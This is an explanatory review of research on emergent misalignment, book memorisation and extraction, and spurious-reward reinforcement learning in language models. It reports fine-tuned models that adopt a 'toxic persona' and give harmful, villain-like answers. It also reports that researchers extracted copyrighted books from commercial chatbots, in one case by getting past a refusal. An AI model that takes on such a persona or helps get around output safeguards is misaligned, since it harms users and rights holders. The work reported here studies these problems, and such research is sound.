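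The researchers fine-tuned the models by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights, the new table is W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest version, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 10,000 numbers.

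Turner's team got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with 14 billion parameters, and 99% of the answers were coherent. They also found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and after training a single rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix. This account of their results comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that small models resist the effect when trained on insecure code. Their small models did become misaligned when trained on medical advice, so their findings don't necessarily contradict Turner's.

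Soligo, Turner and colleagues then looked inside one of these models in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They recorded its activations during misaligned and aligned answers and took the difference between the averages:

v = average activation in misaligned answers − average activation in aligned answers

The resulting direction, v, is a list of numbers, one for each number in the layer's activations. Researchers can test what v does by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes, or by removing the part of the activations that points along v. If v has length 1 and h is an activation, removal replaces h with h − (h·v)v. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removal leaves (0, 4).

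Steering the original, well-behaved model along the direction v made it misaligned. Removing v made many different misaligned models more aligned, although Soligo's team had calculated it from only one of them. Together, these results make it unlikely that v merely accompanied bad answers in one model.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how similarly fine-tuning had changed three of the models Turner's team had published, one for each kind of bad advice. On a scale where 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activations in exactly the same direction, the three scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random additions of the same kind. All three started as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so their activations can be compared number by number, but the agreement is also less surprising than it would be between unrelated models.

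### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI could study GPT-4o's activations directly, which Betley's team could not. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published an analysis that used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside a model. Earlier work on probes had treated these autoencoders as a competing classification method.

A layer's activations are hard to interpret because each number takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a sum of more specific parts:

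x ≈ c + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_m d_m

Here x is the activation for one token, c is a constant, each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and the strengths, a_1 to a_m, depend on the token. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to x with nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Each direction and its strength make up a feature. To learn what a feature represents, researchers look for the texts in which its strength is greatest. If these are all sarcastic film reviews, for example, they may label the feature "scathing review". The label is an interpretation, so they also need to test what the feature does.

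Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pre-training data. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every version became misaligned. To find the features responsible, they ran the original and the misaligned versions on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top thousand features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

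Wang and colleagues named the most effective feature the "toxic persona" because it was strongest in speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts meant to get a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm and satire.

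Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers favours any change that makes such answers more probable. Strengthening a malicious character does this, because that character would give bad advice and a helpful assistant would not. But the character also has opinions about dictators and crime, which appear when someone asks about those subjects. This explanation fits Betley's security course result, since a helpful teacher might write flawed code for students who asked for it.

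The feature's strength separated every misaligned version from every aligned one that Wang and colleagues examined. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. The researchers propose using such features as an early warning, but did not test one while training a commercial product.

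They also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps with four examples each, a total the paper gives as 120. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training it on the same amount of correct health advice instead brought the rate down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned fully to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice may have suppressed the general misbehaviour without undoing what the model had learned.

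### Looking for the persona before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a character already present in the model, researchers should be able to find it in the original model. Two 2026 studies looked for such a character in open models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's method to two Gemma models, one Llama and one Qwen, for which other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. As in GPT-4o, features for sarcasm, manipulation and unrestricted characters grew stronger. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, steering with one such feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time without any harmful fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features the team selected caused misalignment when used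 for steering. Randomly chosen features, which the team tested in three of the models, almost never did.

Vetter and colleagues then investigated what text might have produced these features. The developers of the four models had not published their training data, so the team searched a million web pages from the open dataset used to train the fully open OLMo models. The pages that activated the features most strongly included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical political writing. The search showed what kind of text the features respond to, but testing whether such text created them would have required adding or removing it during pre-training, which the team could not afford.

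Training on the pages did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, even after the team cleaned them and added suitable questions. Misalignment stayed below 5%, and many answers became incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages produced misalignment rates of up to about 11%. Randomly chosen pages processed the same way had a weaker effect, so the subject matter contributed to the misalignment. Either the question-and-answer format or the wording of machine-written text must also matter, but the experiment could not separate the two.

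Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without using any misaligned model. The model processed identical answers under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences in four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. Nadaf calls the shared directions a persona subspace.

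He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice, so the removal may have blocked the effects of fine-tuning altogether rather than just their spread to other subjects.

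Nadaf also trained the same model on Betley's two versions of the insecure code. The ordinary version gave misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and the security-course version gave rates of 4.5% to 8.0%. The contrast that helped define the effect in GPT-4o did not appear in this model's answers, although he found a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training. He also started from a model already trained as an assistant, so he can't say whether the persona subspace came from pre-training.

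### What each group's access made possible

| Researchers | Access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning service for GPT-4o, and weights of open models | Discover the effect and vary the training data |
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Weights of small open models | Simplify the effect, find a direction for it and remove that direction |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's weights, some of its pre-training data and versions without safety training | Find and steer features in the closed model itself |
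| Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning service for GPT-4o, and weights of 12 open models | Compare models and follow the open ones through training |
| Vetter and colleagues | Weights and published autoencoders for four open models, and a separate open dataset | Repeat OpenAI's analysis and look for related web pages |
| Nadaf | Weights of one open model | Find a persona subspace beforehand and block it during fine-tuning |

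Discovering emergent misalignment didn't require open weights, but outside researchers needed them to study its mechanism. OpenAI could examine GPT-4o more closely than any outsider could, and it probably would have found the toxic persona feature without the work on Qwen. Outside researchers can repeat OpenAI's training experiments on a GPT model if the company offers that model for fine-tuning, but they can't look for the feature in GPT-4o. They can only look for similar features in models they can download, as Vetter and colleagues did. Betley's finding spread from outside researchers to OpenAI in about four months, and a university group then used OpenAI's method on open models.

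OpenAI's access also let Wang and colleagues test a rival explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training, so that older behaviour returns. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, though they note that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the normal version, so the loss of refusal training can't be the whole explanation. However, that version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have weakened that training.

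### How far the agreement supports a shared mechanism

The studies give good evidence for the same kind of explanation in several model families. Soligo's and OpenAI's teams used different models and different methods of finding directions, yet both produced misalignment by adding a direction and reduced it by removing the direction. Vetter and colleagues found similar effects in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. These results don't establish that the same internal computation occurs in all of these models.

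Tests that add a direction to a model are weaker evidence than tests that remove one from a misaligned model. Any model trained on a large part of the web can write like a villain, so it probably has some direction that produces such writing. Strengthening that direction would produce villainous answers even if fine-tuning on bad advice worked in some other way. The results of removing directions are mixed. When Nadaf removed his persona subspace from an already misaligned model, only about 36% of the misalignment went away. In two of Vetter's four models, removing the features that were best at producing misalignment did not consistently reduce it after fine-tuning.

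A feature's direction, like a trained probe, applies only to one model, so researchers cannot directly compare the numbers in GPT-4o's toxic persona direction with those of a feature in Gemma. The claim that the two features match is based on the texts that activate them, the labels people give them and the effects of steering with them.

Models fine-tuned from the same starting model can be compared in more detail. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on each of Turner's three kinds of bad advice and looked for the attention heads that contributed most to misalignment in each version. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. When they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model, misalignment fell from 51% to 13% in the financial version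 and from 42% to 11% in the sports version. In the medical version it fell only from 39% to 23%, and replacing random heads instead lowered it to 34%. They measured these rates on just nine questions, and they note that they can't tell whether the result holds in other designs, because all three versions came from the same model.

Even within one model family, emergent misalignment and its remedies depend on how researchers train the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with training all the weights of Qwen2.5 models and found, as Nadaf reports, that the method and the number of weights it could adjust affected whether emergent misalignment appeared. They tried to prevent it in a model with 7 billion weights by steering away from the persona direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, possibly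 because training compensated for the steering. They ran each condition only once, but a company that copied the remedy without testing it on its own model could make misalignment worse.

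## Measuring memorised books in open models and then in commercial ones

Emergent misalignment appears only after someone retrains a model, but another problem, memorisation, can be present from the day of release. A model has memorised a passage from its training data if its weights encode the passage precisely enough for someone to reconstruct it. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word has almost certainly memorised it, but it may also have memorised passages that nobody manages to extract.

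Memorisation matters for copyright because a model's weights might count as an unlicensed copy of a book, and users might obtain the text without paying. It matters for privacy because text collected from the web can include home addresses or medical details, which a model could reveal to strangers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published an early extraction study in 2021, and most later research estimated how much of its training data a model memorises on average. But copyright cases are about particular books, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

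### The probability of an exact passage

Cooper and colleagues take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, give the model the first 50 and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. As in the grammar tests, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, here p_1 to p_50:

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_50

With 50 factors, P is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of almost every token.

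| Probability of each token | P for 50 tokens | Average number of attempts per exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.0009 | About 1,060 |
| 0.50 | Less than 0.000000000000001 | About 1,100 trillion |

The team counts a passage as extractable if P is at least 0.001. In the 30-billion-weight version of the first LLaMA, a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* had a P of 0.352, or about 0.98 per token.

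A researcher who can only read a model's replies can't measure P this way. If P is 0.005, ten replies will include the exact passage only about 5% of the time, so she would probably conclude that the model had not memorised it. She also couldn't tell from ten replies without a match whether P is one in a thousand or one in a quadrillion. She could collect a thousand replies per passage, but the team's method divides *The Great Gatsby* into about 27,000 overlapping passages, so she would need about 27 million replies to test one model on one short novel. With the weights, she can run the model once on each passage, read off the probability of every correct token and multiply those probabilities together.

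### Most books and a few exceptions

To test a whole book, Cooper and colleagues moved their 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. They calculated the book's coverage, the share of its text in at least one extractable passage. The team tested 13 open-weight models in an early version of the study, which first appeared in May 2025. In the current version, they test 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train Llama and EleutherAI used to train Pythia. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

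Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table shows the coverage of two other books at stricter thresholds, including *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta.

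| Model | Book | P at least 0.01 | P at least 0.1 | P at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
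| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was 96.3% at the team's usual threshold of 0.001. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers, had expected figures of one or two percent, according to Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* (2025).

The researchers checked whether their method would find memorisation where there was none. They ran it on Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, and on four books published after Meta trained Llama 3.1. The only extractable text was boilerplate, such as copyright notices, and famous quotations that the models had probably seen elsewhere. In one of the new novels, P for the remaining passages never exceeded about a trillionth of the threshold. These checks make false positives unlikely,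 and the team thinks its results underestimate memorisation.

Models from several developers had memorised parts of popular books, but the amounts differed widely. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for an early DeepSeek model of similar size. Newer Llama models usually memorised more than older ones of the same size, although Meta had trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues attribute these differences to training choices, such as whether the developer removes duplicate texts.

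Different models probably memorise some of the same passages because those passages are repeated often online. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both parts contain widely quoted lines. Most personal details appear online far less often, so the results for books are a poor guide to how often models memorise private information.

Coverage also depends on how much of the book the prompt contains. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. For some other books, longer prompts made little difference.

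A reader would need half the book for the prompts, so a high coverage figure does not mean that she could obtain the book this way. Cooper and colleagues tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D", with no further text from the book. Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The team used a search method that compares several likely continuations at each step, and its software inserted the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

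### What came out of four commercial products

The models in this study were base models, without the fine-tuning and filters of a commercial chatbot. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether books could also be extracted from commercial products. They could not see the models' probabilities, so they compared the text each product wrote with the real book. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

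The team tested fourteen books in August and September 2025. Thirteen were old enough to be in the training data, and Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised most of them. The fourteenth was a novel published on 31 July 2025, which was very unlikely to be in the training data. As expected, the team could not extract it from any of the products. The extraction results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were much higher.

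| Product | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-exact stretch | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

In 2023, an earlier team extracted exact passages of up to slightly more than 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, from ChatGPT. Ahmed and colleagues also extracted at least 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, from Claude. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. But the 4.0% of *Harry Potter* they extracted from GPT-4.1 still came to about 3,200 words.

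The table can't be used to rank the products. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each product and mostly reported a single run per book, the one that recovered the most text. Safeguards also affected the results, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A more intensive approach extracted more from GPT-4.1, so it had memorised more than it produced before refusing.

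The researchers limited the number of books they tested because a run on Claude often cost more than $100. They also kept their tests within about a month because companies change their products.

### What each study can establish

The study of open-weight models estimates how much of a book a model has memorised, so it can also provide evidence that a model has memorised little. It found, for example, that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised very little of *Sandman Slim*, at least when the prompts are short. The study of commercial products shows that extraction is possible and gives what Ahmed and colleagues call a loose lower bound on memorisation. None of the four products reproduced *The Duchess War*, a historical romance. They may not have memorised it, their safeguards may have stopped them from reproducing it, or a different approach might have succeeded.

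Ahmed and colleagues used the open-weight study to choose books that a large model was likely to have memorised, which helped because a single run could cost more than $100. They also took from it the idea of generating a book a little at a time from a short opening and the use of a newly published novel as a control, and they began with the same text-matching algorithm. Three researchers, including Cooper, worked on both studies.

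But because of this choice of books, the commercial results are not typical of books in general. They show that heavy memorisation of a few famous books also occurs in closed models. Widespread copies online are a plausible cause in both open and closed models, but nobody outside the companies can count the copies in their training data. The amount Llama memorised also did not predict the amounts memorised by the commercial products, just as it had not predicted those for Qwen and DeepSeek.

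### A dispute over measurement

Lawyers have taken an interest in this evidence, so how memorisation is measured matters outside computer science. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper writes that current and prospective plaintiffs have asked him about another study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which they hope to cite. That study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then prompted them with plot summaries of passages from 81 books. In the highest results it reported, a model could reproduce 85% to 90% of a book.

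Cooper's main objection is that the study counted any match of five or more words and pooled the matches from 100 replies per passage. Researchers usually require 50 tokens, because a good writer could produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table" without having read the book. The summaries may also have supplied some of the matching words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no reply matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

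*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* included a control in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on invented stories instead of real books. Coverage fell, but it was still 19.4% for GPT-4o on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper argues that the test should have included books published after the models' training, as his own studies did. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the 85% to 90% is memorisation. He accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction, and he finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more. He is also defending the standard his own work uses, but the lack of a test on newer books is still a weakness.

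### Responses from companies and courts

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. When the period ended, the method still worked on some of the products. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app by then, but companies regularly retire old models, so its removal is not evidence of a response to the findings.

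Google had already told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI had made a similar statement, as Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry to Its Core* recounts. Both book studies contradict these statements, at least in their general form. Llama 3.1 70B could not have written out *Harry Potter* from a few words unless its weights encoded the book in some way, though not as a text file.

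Two American judgments in June 2025, in cases against Meta and Anthropic, held that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. But in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both the memorised text in a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed.

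The measurements don't clearly favour either side in these disputes. They undermine the claim that models learn only general patterns, but they also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a court would have to establish what each model had memorised from each book. None of the 14 models had memorised even 0.4% of Kadrey's own novel, for example.

Developers who publish their weights may face a greater legal risk than those who don't. If the weights of Llama 3.1 70B count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download could count as the distribution of another copy. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work infringed. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but warn that copyright law may have this effect.

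Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. They predict that American courts will find that a model contains a copy of a book only if the book is easy to extract. Under this test, a passage that emerges once in a thousand attempts might not count as a copy, while a whole novel that the model reproduces from its first few words probably would. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

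The conditions of a test may also matter in court. The law professor Matthew Sag has proposed a brief supporting fair use in the New York litigation against OpenAI. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that the court should judge a model by what it produces under realistic conditions. A judge who agreed might give little weight to text that researchers obtained only by getting around a product's safeguards.

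## Training experiments that depended on one model family

If a model has already memorised the answers to a test, researchers who use that test to judge a training method may wrongly credit the method for the model's correct answers. In 2025, researchers suspected that this had happened with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. These models got much better at a mathematics test in an experiment that trained them by scoring their answers at random, while models from other families mostly didn't improve.

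### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts instead of on examples of good answers. If a program can check the answers, nobody has to score them by hand. The software has the model write several solutions to a problem, then gives each a 1 if its final answer is right and a 0 if not. It raises the probability of the solutions that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. DeepSeek made this method popular with R1, and most open reasoning models now depend on it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in the scoring.

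The strength of each push comes from a group-relative formula:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here r_i is the score of solution i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. The first solution gets 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the first solution more probable and those of the other three less probable.

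If a coin toss for each solution replaces the answer key, the scores might again come out as 1, 0, 0, 0, but 0, 1, 1, 1 is equally likely and gives the first solution −1.73 instead of 1.73. Every outcome has an equally likely opposite, so over many groups the pushes on a solution average zero, whether it is right or wrong. This is true even if the model usually answers correctly, because most of the solutions that score 0 are then correct too.

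### Random scores on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics. The team, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, changed the rule for giving a score of 1 and kept everything else the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems.

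| What earned a score of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The same training did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and made some of them worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when the scores were correct. Shao's team then tried two recently published training methods that need few or no correct answers on all these families. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

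The researchers looked for something Qwen2.5-Math-7B did that the other models didn't. It wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. After training on random scores, it used code in as many as 95.6% of its solutions. To test whether the code helped cause the gain, the team made models start every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." With no further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

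Writing code can't fully explain the gains. When the team gave no reward to solutions containing Python, rewarding the format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

### Test questions that the model could finish

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed memorization as a simpler explanation. They gave models the first part of a test question and checked whether the models could supply the rest. When given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 problem about powers of 2 and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different problem.

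The next table shows how often each model completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could not complete the questions from the newer tests, as would be expected if its training data had included the older ones. It is hard to explain otherwise why a model could recite more than half the questions in one test and none in another. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, a slightly higher share than it had solved in Shao's experiment, when it was given the full problems.

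The gains from random scores followed a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues reported that training with random scores raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, scoring rules other than the correct one changed the result by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

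Wu's team also built a test that no model could have seen. Their program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often had many decimal places, so a model would almost never match one exactly, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, and separately on 700 with ten, keeping 300 of each for testing. Training with correct scores steadily improved the model. Random scores made training unstable and did not reliably improve it, and reversed scores quickly ruined its performance.

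Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of Qwen's gains on MATH-500. The results with partial questions are strong evidence that Qwen had seen the test. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

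Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does worse when software wraps each question in the standard chat format, and Wu's team found that much of the improvement from training only brought the model back to its score without that format. Shao's team reported in a follow-up note, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a prompt unrelated to the problem improved the MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in this and other papers with official or standardised results. They argued that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

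### Clipping and stronger models

Memorised answers and a tendency to write Python don't explain how random scores could bring out either one, since the scores' effects on the model average zero. Shao's team suspected clipping, a limit that keeps training stable. The software usually updates the model several times from one batch of solutions. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its starting value, say by 20%, the software ignores any score that would move it further.

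Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two tokens. One starts at a probability of 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6. If chance carries it above 0.6, only downward pushes count, and if it drops below 0.4, only upward pushes count, so it tends to move back towards that range. The other token starts at 0.85, so its upper limit is 1.02. Because a probability can't exceed 1, that limit never blocks upward pushes, but the lower limit of 0.68 still blocks some downward ones. On balance, random scores therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. In Qwen's case that could be Python code, a memorised answer or both.

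When Shao's team switched clipping off, random scores no longer produced a reliable gain, and the share of solutions with code didn't rise in the same way. Some of these runs still improved by chance.

In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues disputed this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated an upper limit on how much clipping can contribute and argued that it is too small to teach a model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's output less varied, which doesn't by itself make the output more accurate. They also reported gains from random scores in Llama and QwQ models, and argued that contamination of Qwen's mathematics models therefore couldn't be the full explanation. QwQ is weak support for this because Alibaba's Qwen team developed it too. The Llama result is stronger evidence, but it conflicts with what Shao and Wu found. Chen's team also relied mainly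 on MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues proposed that model strength determines the outcome. A strong model writes few wrong solutions, so random scores reward few mistakes and do little damage, but they can do more harm to a weak model, which writes many wrong solutions.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination inside the models. They examined a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao's team had trained with misleading scores. As such training went on, the model became more certain of the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers together. Llama and OLMo became less certain of the answers and also worse at predicting the full text. They then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time. Copying them into any layer up to the 20th made the original give many more correct answers,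 but the benefit dropped sharply at the 21st. In Llama, copying activations hardly helped at any layer. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling certain units in Qwen's middle layers.

These interventions show which parts of Qwen's network were involved when training on misleading scores changed its answers. They are less convincing as evidence that Qwen was recalling memorized answers, because Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Learning to use code more often, or to present answers properly, would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. On LiveMathBench, which Qwen could not recite, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the scores were correct, wrong or random. Yan's team attributes that gain to better formatting and abilities the model already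 had.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping more firmly than before, and they now write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### The same experiment on OLMo checkpoints

Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in data, design and training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, instead compared checkpoints of a single model, OLMo 2 7B. They trained each on newly generated arithmetic word problems, once with correct scores and once with random ones.

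After 34 billion tokens of OLMo's pre-training, neither correct nor random scores raised accuracy. After 3,896 billion, correct scores raised it by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random scores added 4.3 points. OLMo's developers then switched from mostly web text to a selected mixture with more task-focused material, a stage known as mid-training. Only 5 billion tokens into that stage, random scores raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

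The effect of random scores varied widely across twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. This may be why Shao's team saw no benefit in the OLMo models it tested. Whether an OLMo model responds to random scores seems to depend on both the version and the test.

Mao's team used two of these checkpoints to test whether model strength is what matters. One came from the end of the web-text stage and the other from 5 billion tokens later. Each checkpoint generated a set of solutions, and the researchers gave the solutions random scores. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each.

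| Who wrote the solutions | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

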